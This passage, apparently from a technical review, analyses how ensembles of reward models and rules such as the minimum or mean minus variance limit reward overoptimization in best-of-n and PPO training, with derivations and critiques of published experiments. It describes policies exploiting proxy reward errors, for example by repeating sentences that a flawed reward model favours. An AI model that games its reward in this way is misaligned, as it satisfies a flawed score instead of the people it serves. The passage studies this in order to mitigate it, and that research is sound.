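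Taking the minimum systematically changes which response wins only when the spread of scores differs between responses. With five members, a response with a noise level of 1 loses 1.16 points on average and one with a noise level of 0.2 loses 0.23, so the first needs a lead of 0.93 to win. Under these assumptions, the minimum behaves like a lower confidence bound, and the developer sets its constant, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing the number of members.

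The minimum becomes harsher as members are added, and with 100 members it would sit about 2.5 standard deviations below the truth. In the Bayesian calculation, more members make the average more accurate, so the penalty for a given disagreement should shrink in proportion to 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of members. A developer who believes that the members are noisy measurements of the same quantity has no reason to want a penalty that grows with k. Such a penalty makes sense only for someone who thinks that each new member might be the first to detect a real flaw.

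### An adversary with a budget

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They start with the usual KL-penalized objective, with penalty strength β, but treat a response's reward as uncertain, with probability distribution p. For an ensemble of k models, p gives each model's score a weight of 1/k. They then look for the single number that should stand in for the reward.

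Their answer imagines an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q and pays for the change. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }.

Solving this takes two steps. First define the tilted distribution Q*, which is proportional to p·e^(−r/β), so that low scores gain weight and high scores lose it. Its normalizing constant is C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]. Next, substitute log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log C into the adversary's total. For any Q at all, the total becomes

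−β·log C + β·KL(Q‖Q*).

The second term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and the effective reward is

r̃ = −β·log E_p[e^(−r/β)],

which for an ensemble is a soft minimum:

r̃ = −β·log[(1/k)·Σ e^(−r_i/β)].

For example, response C has four scores near 2.45 and one of 0.7. At β = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the 0.7 score from 20% to 59%, which lowers the average from 2.10 to 1.42. The KL penalty adds 0.36, for a total of 1.78. For response A, the adversary cuts the weight of the 6.9 outlier from 20% to less than 0.1%, and the total is 1.24.

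The familiar rules are special cases. When β is very large, any tilt is too expensive and r̃ is the mean. When β approaches zero, tilting is free and r̃ is the lowest score. In between, the soft minimum lies at or above the lowest score by no more than β·log k, which for five members at β = 1 is 1.61. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the logarithm of E_p[e^(−r/β)] is exactly −μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and so

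r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

That is mean minus variance with λ = 1/(2β). At β = 1 the λ is 0.5, and the results for the three responses are:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (very large β) | 2.20 | 1.50 | 2.10 | A |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | 1.24 | 1.50 | 1.78 | C |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | −0.57 | 1.50 | 1.85 | C |
| Minimum (β near 0) | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.70 | B |

As β rises, the soft minimum picks B up to about 0.55, then C up to about 24, and then A.

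The normal form is a good approximation for C but not for A, whose scores are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues write the soft minimum as a series whose next term depends on the skew of the scores, and they suggest estimating such corrections from larger ensembles. For C, adding this term gives 1.77, almost the exact value. For A, it gives 2.66, which is higher than the mean, so the corrected rule would reward disagreement instead of penalizing it.

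The soft minimum avoids most of the oddities of mean minus variance. It never drops when a member's score rises, and it always lies between the lowest score and the mean. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal form as the default for small ensembles, because the soft minimum at small β is very sensitive to a single low score and, with few members, its estimate is too high on average. Those drawbacks are real, but mean minus variance also handles outliers badly, as A's total of −0.57 shows.

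The derivation uses β twice, to weight the penalty for moving the policy and the penalty for tilting the reward. Hahami and colleagues say that the two weights need not be equal and that they set them equal for simplicity. This choice conveniently adjusts λ when the scores are rescaled. If all the scores triple, β must also triple to keep the KL penalty's relative strength, and this divides 1/(2β) by three, as λ requires.

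But the values of λ given by 1/(2β) look implausibly large. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) ran PPO on a safety task with β between 0.001 and 0.05, which gives a λ between 10 and 500. A λ of 0.5 worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. The two setups use different reward scales, but probably not different enough to explain the gap. A λ of 10 would take 5 points off response C and leave it far below its lowest score.

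The mathematics shows what the conservative rules amount to for a developer who has already decided to be conservative, but it can't justify assuming an adversary in the first place. A developer who wants the highest expected reward can average over p before optimizing, which gives the mean. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian variant, in which the probability that a response counts as "optimal" rises exponentially with its reward. This gives β·log E_p[e^(r/β)], which is above the mean, so uncertainty raises the score. They adopt the pessimistic version to guard against reward hacking.

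The paper reports no experiments and supports mean minus variance only by inference. Other groups found that the rule works, so the paper concludes that the members' scores are probably fairly symmetric with a single peak. It also suggests that a tuned λ may be compensating for ensembles whose disagreement doesn't match their true uncertainty, which would explain why the best λ in practice differs from the theoretical one.

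### What averaging removes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for the mean rule. They assume that the members are independent draws from some training process, that all rewards are bounded, and that the average over infinitely many members would equal the gold reward exactly. Under these assumptions, the gold reward of a policy optimized perfectly against the mean of k members approaches that of a policy optimized against the gold reward itself. The bound on the shortfall shrinks as 1/√k, so quadrupling the number of members halves it.

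The proof starts from the known solution of the KL-penalized problem, in which the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. The gain in gold reward can then be written as a covariance under the original policy, and a standard inequality bounds the shortfall by

(W/β) × (standard deviation of the gold reward) × (root-mean-square error of the proxy).

Averaging k independent, unbiased members divides the last factor by √k. The constant W can be as large as e^(2B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward.

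This constant is the weak point. Take rewards between −1 and 1, standard deviations of 0.5 for both the gold reward and each member's error, and five members. At β = 2 the bound on the shortfall is 0.15. At β = 0.5 it is about 12, although no two rewards on that scale differ by more than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The β values in the PPO sweep were at least ten times smaller again. (W has an alternative limit that doesn't involve β, one over the probability of a response, but for long responses that is astronomically large.)

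The dependence on β reflects a real effect, since scoring errors distort the optimal policy more when β is small. Overestimating a response's score by δ multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by exp(δ/β). An error of 1 point multiplies the odds by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The assumption that errors average out to zero is stronger still. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, but they give an example of how it could arise. Suppose people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. The Bradley-Terry loss is then the same whatever constant a reward model adds to all its refusals. Unlike a constant added to every response to a prompt, this one can change which response scores highest, even under the mean. Averaging reduces the error if training randomness gives the members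 different constants, but not if they all inherit the same bias from a shared pretrained network.

### Errors that members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, replace independence with a correlation ρ between the errors of any two members. If each member's error has variance s², the error of the ensemble mean has variance

s²·[1/k + ρ·(k − 1)/k].

At ρ = 0, the variance of the ensemble mean is s²/k. At ρ = 0.5, five members reduce it only to 0.6·s², and an infinite number would reduce it to 0.5·s². In general, k members reduce variance as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent members, so five members with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones.

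The expected disagreement is

s²·(1 − ρ)·(k − 1)/k,

so it falls as the correlation rises, while the error of the mean grows. This undermines the Bayesian calculation above, which estimated the error variance of the mean as σ²/(k − 1). With five members and ρ = 0.5 that estimate is on average 0.1·s² when the true value is 0.6·s², and the developer would shrink the scores far too little. The ensemble looks most trustworthy just when its members fail together.

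No statistic computed from the ensemble's scores alone can separate a response's true quality from an error that every member shares. Each member's score is the response's true quality, plus a constant for the prompt, plus that member's error. If we add to the true quality any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidates, and subtract h from every member's error, the scores stay the same even though the shared error has changed by h. For example, if all five members give a response 1.5, its true quality could be 1.5, or it could be 0.5 with every member overrating it by one point. Distinguishing these cases requires either evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels or checkable answers, or an extra assumption about the errors.

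Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage from best-of-n. They assume that the error of the ensemble mean has variance v and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The largest error among n candidates then averages at most √(2v·log n). To derive this, note that for any positive t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all candidates. Taking averages and logarithms, then dividing by t, limits the average largest error to (log n)/t + t·v/2. This limit is smallest at t = √(2·log n / v), where it equals √(2v·log n).

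To turn this into a loss, compare the winner with the truly best candidate. The winner has the higher ensemble score, so its shortfall in quality cannot exceed the difference between the two errors. That difference is at most the largest error minus the smallest, and hence

average loss in true quality ≤ 2·√(2v·log n).

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates n, increasing by a factor of 1.84 from 16 candidates to 12,500. The KL distance of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, so at large n the bound grows approximately as the square root of the KL distance, which is the variable Gao and colleagues used for their curves. Reducing the correlation between five ensemble members from 0.5 to zero would divide the bound by √3, or about 1.7.

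The bound is an upper limit, usually far above the actual loss. In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. Afrin and Shihab prove that the bound also holds when a search adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors stay equally well behaved given everything observed so far in the search. They say this does not cover training in which the policy keeps changing and the condition can fail. PPO is that kind of training, because it moves the policy towards responses that the reward models were not trained on.

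Their audit gives a first empirical estimate of ρ for real reward models. They measured the errors of four reward models (two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral) against a fifth, Llama-based model outside the ensemble. The average of the four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. With 32 candidates per prompt and SmolLM2 as the generator, going from one model to four reduced how much the score overstated the winner's quality from 1.19 to 0.80, but the loss in quality relative to the best candidate fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. The pattern was similar with a small Qwen model as the generator.

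The figure of 1.5 is probably too low, because noise in the yardstick model enters every member's measured error in the same way and so looks like shared error. For example, if four members had independent errors of variance 1 and the yardstick had a noise variance of 0.5, the calculation would give two effective members instead of four. Using two yardsticks with independent errors should cancel this effect, and in simulation it does. With real models, Afrin and Shihab found that two candidate yardsticks had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of them must be a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, so the size of the shared error there is unknown.

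Their direct comparison of aggregation rules avoids the problem by using math questions with checkable answers. Five reward models scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test questions, but only 44 of the questions had a correct answer among the candidates. The mean rule selected a correct answer 12 times. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and a rule that weights members by the covariance of their errors each did so 13 times, and the best single model did so 9 times. Averaged over all possible subsets, five-member ensembles beat single models by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The generator, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, gave so few correct answers that a test of this size could have missed a sizeable advantage for either the mean or the conservative rules.

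## Synthetic experiments with best-of-n

In a synthetic experiment, the same model supplies the training labels and measures quality, so researchers don't need an independent measure. Coste and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on aggregation rules. They released it in 2023 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

### The design

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues but used public models and data. Their policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from Pythia, an open family of models in many sizes. Their gold model is a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback. The gold model was trained on comparisons made by crowdworkers, who tended to prefer longer responses, so it probably gives longer responses higher scores.

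The proxies started as Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Replacing the layer that predicts words with a score output reduced them to 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters (7M, 44M and 1.3B below). The gold model is about 160 times the size of the middle proxy but only about five times the size of the largest.

The policy and proxies were first trained on 10,000 example answers. The policy then generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the response that the gold model scored higher was labeled as preferred. In a second version of this dataset, 25% of the labels were flipped, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. Each proxy was trained on one of the two versions for five epochs (passes through the data), and the proxies reached 60% to 75% validation accuracy.

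Each ensemble has five members that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the added output layer and the order of the training examples. All members use the same pretrained network and, in the noisy version, the same incorrect labels. Coste and colleagues considered giving each member only part of the data, which would have made the members differ more, but training on less data raised validation loss and worsened performance.

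The number of epochs may matter more for an ensemble than for a single model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which also used AlpacaFarm data with 25% label noise, members had to train for at least three epochs for the ensemble to prevent overoptimization. For single reward models, Gao and colleagues found that four epochs gave the same gold reward as one. The difference may arise because longer training makes ensemble members differ more, but the two experiments also used different models and data.

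Other groups have reused the setup with changes. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) keeps the gold model but uses three members per ensemble and a variance penalty of 0.1. Coste and colleagues use five members and, in their main best-of-n results, a penalty of 0.5, so the two papers' "UWO" results come from rather different scoring rules.

### One pool of responses for every n

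To plot gold reward against n, Coste and colleagues need estimates at many values of n. They use an estimator from *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering model that searches the web, because drawing fresh responses for each n would be wasteful. With fresh draws, 12,500 responses would give one estimate at n = 12,500 and none at any smaller n.

The estimator starts with N responses to a prompt, sorted by proxy reward from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest). Now consider every possible subset of n responses. The response at rank i wins a subset if it belongs to it and the other n − 1 responses all come from the i − 1 below it. That happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With G_i for the gold reward of the response at rank i, the estimate is

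gold reward at n = Σ from i = n to N of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)]·G_i.

Each subset is a random sample of n responses, so the gold reward of its winner is an unbiased estimate of the expected gold reward under best-of-n. The average over subsets is also unbiased, even though the subsets overlap.

Suppose four responses, in order of proxy reward, have gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. There are six possible pairs. The second response wins one, the third wins two and the fourth wins three, so the estimate at n = 2 is (0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/6 = 0.53. The full curve is:

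| n | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.30 |

The gold score rises and then falls as n grows because the response the proxy scores highest is not the one the gold model scores highest. The same pool of responses works for every aggregation rule, because changing the rule changes only how the responses are ranked.

The top-ranked response gets a weight of n/N. With N = 12,500 and n = 1,000, about 24 responses per prompt effectively contribute to the estimate, whereas separate batches would provide only 12 or 13 winners. At n = 12,500, only one response per prompt contributes, so the estimates are noisiest at large n, where overoptimization appears. Averaging over 1,000 prompts greatly reduces this noise. If the winners' gold rewards had a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the standard error would be about 0.03. But neighboring points on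 a curve share most of their responses and therefore most of their errors, so a smooth downturn may not be real.

*WebGPT* used the estimator to predict human preferences, with a second reward model, trained on separate data, in the gold model's role. The predictions were good up to n = 64, but the paper expected them to be too optimistic for large enough n, because the search would eventually exploit the second model's errors as well. The best-of-n curves of Coste and colleagues extend to an n almost 200 times larger than 64, where people might well not share the gold model's preferences.

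### The curves for 44M proxies

At n = 12,500, all three rules finish about 30% above the single reward models with clean labels and about 75% above them with noisy labels. The abstract gives 70% for noisy labels, and the paper's list of findings puts "up to" before both figures. The baseline is the average of five runs, each optimizing against one ensemble member.

With noisy labels, gold reward peaks and then falls when responses are scored by the ensemble's mean, but not when they are scored by its minimum or by mean minus variance. With clean labels, none of the three rules overoptimizes in this way. The comparison slightly favors mean minus variance, because its λ of 0.5 was the best-performing value, which a developer could not have identified without a gold model.

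*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit on the gain that plain averaging could produce in a simple case where true rewards are normally distributed. Even a perfect selector can gain only M_n standard deviations over the policy's average, where M_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. M_n is at most √(2·log n), and at n = 12,500 it is about 3.9. If the proxy's errors are also normal, a selector gains M_n times the correlation between its scores and the true reward, so a 30% larger gain requires a 30% higher correlation.

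Averaging five members with independent errors can raise the correlation that much. The gain is 30% if each member's error variance is about equal to the variance of the gold reward, and 75% if it is about 5.3 times as large. (Both percentages take the initial policy's average gold reward as zero.) But if the correlation between members' errors is above about 0.16, averaging can't produce a 75% gain in this model, however noisy the members are. For a 30% gain, the limit on that correlation is about 0.49.

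A correlation as low as 0.16 seems unlikely, since the five members share a pretrained network and all their labels. Part of the 75% gain therefore probably comes from single reward models whose gold reward fell. The normal model can't represent such falls because its curves only rise. An ensemble that avoided only the worst of them would show a large percentage gain.

The paper plots proxy and gold rewards together but does not tabulate the gap between them. Gold reward is on the left axis and proxy reward on the right, so the distance between two curves is not the gap. In best-of-n, the expected proxy reward cannot fall as n grows, because adding samples cannot lower the highest proxy score. The gap therefore widens wherever gold reward falls, as it does for the mean with noisy labels. For the two conservative rules, the curves show only that gold reward did not fall up to 8.4 nats.

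Yang, Robeyns, Coste and colleagues (2024) ran a closely related experiment in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, with the same policy, gold model, 12,500 samples and 1,000 prompts. The proxies start from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but training changes only small added matrices (a method called LoRA). The paper also estimates each proxy's own uncertainty by fitting a normal distribution around the learned weights after training and converting it into a variance for each score. The distribution's width depends on how sharply the training objective drops when the weights change.

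The plain average of several proxies did significantly better than a single proxy. Yang and colleagues compared two uncertainty penalties for single proxies, one based on the standard deviation and one on the variance. They performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better at low KL distances. Both penalties use one model's uncertainty about its own score, not disagreement between ensemble members, so this result is only indirect evidence about the ensemble rules. It does suggest that the exact form of a penalty matters less than one might expect from the oddities of the variance formula.

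### Win rates against single models

Coste and colleagues also report win rates, judged by gold reward, against single reward models of the same size. All the figures are for n = 12,500. They are percentages averaged over the five single models, with the standard deviation across those five:

| Proxy size and labels | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44M, clean | 54.9 ± 0.9 | 57.1 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.9 |
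| 44M, 25% flipped | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 58.3 ± 0.8 | 58.2 ± 1.0 |
| 7M, 25% flipped | 57.7 ± 1.4 | 58.8 ± 1.4 | 61.3 ± 1.4 |
| 1.3B, 25% flipped | 72.3 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 0.8 |

Most of the gain comes from using an ensemble instead of a single model. Averaged over the four rows, the mean wins 60.7% of comparisons, the minimum 61.4% and mean minus variance 62.6%. The mean is about 11 points above an even 50%, and the conservative rules add another 1 or 2.

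The minimum is not reliably better than the mean. It beats the mean by 2.2 points with clean labels at 44M, by about 1 point at 7M and by half a point with noisy labels at 44M. At 1.3B it is 1.1 points worse. Mean minus variance beats the mean in every row, most clearly at 7M, by 3.6 points.

The two 44M rows don't fit the curves well. The mean overoptimizes only with noisy labels, yet it also comes closest to the conservative rules with those labels. With clean labels, it trails them by more than 2 points. But the win rate measures only the final policy, at n = 12,500, so under noise the mean may have peaked higher than the conservative rules and then fallen to about their level.

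The standard deviations measure how much the result depends on which single model is the opponent. They don't include variation between ensembles, because each setting has only one. The choice of prompts also adds error: with 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% against one opponent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Using the same prompts and opponents for every rule cancels some of this error, but a half-point difference is still too small to mean anything. The minimum's deficit at 1.3B could be chance, though the 3.6-point lead at 7M is less likely to be.

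The paper's description of the win rate also doesn't cover ties, where an ensemble and a single model choose the same response. If ties happened on 20% of prompts and counted as half a win, a reported 58% would correspond to 60% on the prompts where the choices differed. Counting ties this way would pull every ensemble's win rate toward 50%, and ties are probably most common when the ensemble's members agree most.

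The 1.3B row stands out, with win rates above 70%, but these are measured against single 1.3B models and don't show how the 1.3B ensemble compares with a smaller one. A large network may be able to memorize many flipped labels in five epochs, and different seeds may memorize them differently, which would leave more independent error for an ensemble to average out. Coste and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they do find that ensembling adds to the gains from larger reward models and more training data.

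The sample answers give some idea of how much better a response with a higher gold reward is. When the prompt asks for the closest airport to Seattle, the response chosen by a single model mentions a direct flight from San Francisco "available on up to dates". The responses chosen by the ensembles are more sensible and all name the right airport, but they put it 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles away, so at most one distance is right. The response chosen by the ensemble minimum also gives the airport code as "SITE". Selecting from 12,500 responses improved the wording here, but a proxy with 44 million parameters is unlikely to score responses by whether the distance is correct.

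### Why clean labels rarely show overoptimization

Coste and colleagues used noisy labels when they reproduced the earlier scaling results, because they found overoptimization hard to observe with the amount of best-of-n sampling they could run. The parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n explains the difficulty. On that curve, the share of the peak gold reward lost by distance d is (d/d_peak − 1)², where d is the square root of the KL distance and d_peak is its value at the peak.

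Suppose a proxy trained on clean labels peaks at 9 nats. An experiment that stops at 8.4 nats never reaches the peak. Seeing even a 5% fall would require about 13.5 nats, or about 1.9 million samples per prompt. Based on the compute that Coste and colleagues report, that would take more than 100,000 GPU hours. Now suppose that noisy labels produce a worse proxy that peaks at 4 nats, or roughly n = 150. By n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, the reward has fallen about 20% from its peak, which is easy to see on a plot. The longest run by Gao and colleagues, at n = 60,000, used almost five times as many samples as Coste and colleagues but increased d by only 9%.

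*AlpacaFarm* reports the same pattern. Best-of-n and PPO both led to overoptimization when the preferences came from a varied pool of simulated annotators with 25% of labels flipped at random, but not when they came from a single GPT-4 prompt, which is a very consistent annotator.

Overoptimization can also occur without flipped labels. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) used proxies built on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons, with no added flips. As n increased, their gold reward rose and then fell. The proxies were poor, with rank correlations with the gold model of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36. Yang and colleagues also saw a single proxy's gold reward start to fall at large n, and their account of the labels mentions no flipping. The absence of overoptimization with clean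 labels in the main experiment is therefore best read as a limit on how far best-of-n could push those particular proxies. How the mean would behave at higher n remains an open question.

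## Synthetic experiments with PPO

Best-of-n can only select from the initial policy's responses. In PPO, each round updates the policy from the previous round, so small changes can add up to responses that the initial policy would almost never generate. This makes PPO a harder test of an aggregation rule. Coste and colleagues ran it with the same policy, proxies, gold model and labels as in their best-of-n experiments.

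### Learning from the combined score

Best-of-n can only choose among its n samples, so it can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the policy being sampled. At n = 12,500, this limits the log of the probability ratio to 9.4, while PPO has no such limit.

The policy in PPO also learns from the combined score at every training step, so a flaw in that score can affect the policy repeatedly. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the minimum and mean minus variance in its PPO runs, applies the score once per response, on the last token (a word or piece of a word), and the KL penalty on every token.

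Suppose five members all score a response at 1.0. Each time the policy repeats a sentence, four members lower their score by 0.1 and the fifth, which has a flaw, raises its score by 0.5. The combined scores are:

| Repetitions | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −1.68 |

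With mean scoring, each extra repetition raises the reward slightly, so PPO keeps adding them. Best-of-n would do much less harm, because the initial policy would rarely write a response with ten repetitions. Worst-case and variance-penalized scoring remove the incentive to repeat, starting with the first repetition.

### Two KL scales

Most of the PPO runs stay within 150 nats, against 8.4 for best-of-n. The two figures are not comparable, partly because Coste and colleagues estimate the PPO distance as half the average squared log ratio.

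Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this estimator with exact values for pairs of normal distributions. It was 0.2% too high at a true distance of 0.005 nats and 25% too high at 0.5 nats. The error could be much larger at a reading of 150, which means the average squared log ratio is 300. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so if the log ratios are for whole responses, the true distance is at most √300, or about 17 nats.

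If Coste and colleagues instead computed the estimate for each token and summed the results, the error would be much smaller. For a response of 256 tokens, their maximum, an estimate of 150 would correspond to a true distance of about 120 nats, assuming the distance is spread evenly across tokens and the log ratios are normally distributed. Their formula is consistent with either method. Best-of-n would need about 90 million samples per prompt to reach even 17 nats.

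A perfect KL estimator would not make the scales comparable either, because PPO can increase KL through changes unrelated to reward. For example, if a policy learns to open every answer with a greeting that it used to write one time in a thousand, that change alone adds 6.9 nats of KL, as much as best-of-2,700 sampling, and the answers may be no better or worse. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

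Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when one plots gold reward against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gold reward, but it peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

### With and without a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, scoring by the ensemble's minimum or by its mean minus variance ends with more gold reward than scoring by the mean or by a single reward model. The first two still overoptimize, though less, whereas in best-of-n gold reward did not fall with either of them.

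A KL penalty with strength β = 0.01 is enough to stop the fall under both rules, with no notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needs β = 0.2 and ends with considerably less gold reward. At β = 0.2, a response loses one point once it is about 150 times as likely as it was at the start. At β = 0.01, it must become e^100 times as likely, which is possible only because long responses start with tiny probabilities.

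Why would such a weak penalty be enough? Under a KL penalty, PPO tends to settle where one more nat of KL distance adds only β to the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance. If it equals a·√KL, for some constant a, its slope is a/(2√KL), and the policy settles at

KL = a²/(4β²).

With a = 1, that is about 6 nats at β = 0.2 and 2,500 nats at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, the run would end long before the penalty held the policy back, which fits the overoptimization of single models under weak penalties. Under a conservative rule, the combined score should flatten once the policy reaches responses on which the members disagree, so its slope would fall below 0.01 much sooner. Without any penalty, the policy would keep drifting as long as the score rose, however slowly. Coste and colleagues don't test this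 explanation, but it accounts for both parts of their result.

Their main PPO plots show each method at the penalty that gave it the best final gold reward:

| Labels | Single model | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 25% flipped | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With noisy labels, the best penalty for single reward models is 0.01, not 0.2. Their policies finish with more gold reward when they overoptimize somewhat than when a strong penalty keeps them close to where they started. The twentyfold difference is in the penalty needed to prevent overoptimization altogether, so it overstates how differently a developer should set β to get the best policy.

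Choosing the best penalty for each method is a fair way to compare what the methods can achieve, but it requires gold scores and doesn't show how much each method depends on the penalty. The mean needed ten times the penalty once the labels were noisy, while the conservative rules did best at 0.01 with or without noise. This gives the conservative rules a practical advantage, because developers rarely know how noisy their labels are.

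With noisy labels, the conservative rules matched or beat the single models' average final reward at every penalty tested, and their lead was largest at small penalties. A strong penalty keeps every policy close to its starting point, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

The main plots average results over three PPO seeds. The others, including the comparison without a penalty, use one seed because Coste and colleagues saw little variation between seeds. As in the best-of-n experiments, each setting has only one ensemble, so repeating PPO doesn't show how much the results would change with a different ensemble.

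### Win rates against single models

As in best-of-n, the win rates below are averages over five single-model opponents, with the standard deviation across them. They compare the final policies and also average over three PPO seeds:

| Proxy size and labels | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44M, clean | 58.1 ± 3.3 | 59.4 ± 3.3 | 60.2 ± 3.4 |
| 44M, 25% flipped | 60.2 ± 3.5 | 62.2 ± 2.9 | 63.0 ± 3.1 |
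| 7M, 25% flipped | 50.8 ± 3.4 | 57.9 ± 3.7 | 59.0 ± 3.7 |
| 1.3B, 25% flipped | 56.2 ± 3.5 | 62.9 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 3.2 |

Averaged over the four rows, the mean wins 56.3% of comparisons, the minimum 60.6% and mean minus variance 61.3%. In best-of-n the same averages were 60.7%, 61.4% and 62.6%. The conservative rules do about as well as in best-of-n, while the mean drops by more than 4 points, so the choice of rule matters more in PPO. At 7M the mean has almost no advantage over a single model.

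At 44M the mean trails the conservative rules by 1 to 3 points, which is within one standard deviation. At 7M and 1.3B it trails by about 7 points, roughly two standard deviations. Because the five opponents are the same for every rule, the differences between rules are probably more reliable than a spread of 3 points suggests. The rules rank in the same order in all four rows, which would happen by chance about one time in 216 if the rows were independent.

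I would not read anything into the difference between the two conservative rules, which is 1.1 points at most and 0.2 at 1.3B.

 The evidence for choosing between them has to come from elsewhere.

The choice of penalty could affect these comparisons. The 44M win rates come from the runs in the main plots, where the mean was used with the penalty that suited it best, but the captions for the 7M and 1.3B runs don't specify the penalty. If those runs used 0.01 throughout, part of the mean's deficit there would come from a penalty too weak for it.

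The win-rate tables list a λ of 0.5, but the example PPO setting in *llm optimization*, the code Coste and colleagues released, is 0.1. In the repetition example above, a λ of 0.1 would reward the first two repetitions and penalize any more. Coste and colleagues report that most reasonable values of λ work well, so the discrepancy may not matter much.

The 1.3B win rates come from the 6,000-step runs, where the ensembles' lead over single models was clearer than after 3,000 steps.

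The sample answers show the damage. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single model wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly calls the airport "a major hub". The ensemble policies wrote shorter, less repetitive answers, but their facts were poor. The minimum policy put the airport 43 miles away, and the mean-minus-variance policy put it 70 miles east of the city. Asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, the mean-minus-variance policy used the phrase "access the data quickly and easily" four times in one answer. The conservative rules reduced the repetition but did not remove it. Coste and colleagues describe these rules' answers as strong, which seems generous.

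### The 10,000-step run

Coste and colleagues also extended PPO to 10,000 steps with 44M proxies, noisy labels and a KL penalty of 0.01, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed stable. They conclude that ensembling removes the need for early stopping and the risk of overoptimization, and that performance seems to stay near its best "no matter how far the model is optimized".

That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which covers one proxy size, one noise level and one KL penalty. The penalty matters most. Gao and colleagues found that without one, the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would take a policy about 11 times as far as 3,000. With a strong enough penalty, the distance levels off. A stable gold reward over 10,000 steps may therefore mean only that the policy stopped moving. The learning rate also falls to a tenth of its starting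 value over a run, which makes late steps smaller.

Plotting KL distance against steps would show whether the policy was still changing. A 10,000-step run with no KL penalty would be a harder test. Both conservative rules already overoptimized in the shorter runs without the penalty, which suggests that the ensembles would fail this test.

If a KL penalty works like early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues, the developer still has to decide when to stop, but does so by choosing β instead of a number of steps. The conservative rules seem to make β easier to choose, because 0.01 worked with both clean and noisy labels. But Coste and colleagues could check that 0.01 worked because they had a gold model.

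Longer training also can't rule out errors that all five members share. A policy that stays close to its starting point may never reach the responses on which all five are wrong, but a more capable policy, or one trained with a weaker penalty, might.

### A separate run with OPT models

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports a partial replication with OPT, a different family of open language models. The policy and the proxies have 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model has 6.7 billion. PPO ran for 15 epochs with three seeds per method, again with noisy labels.

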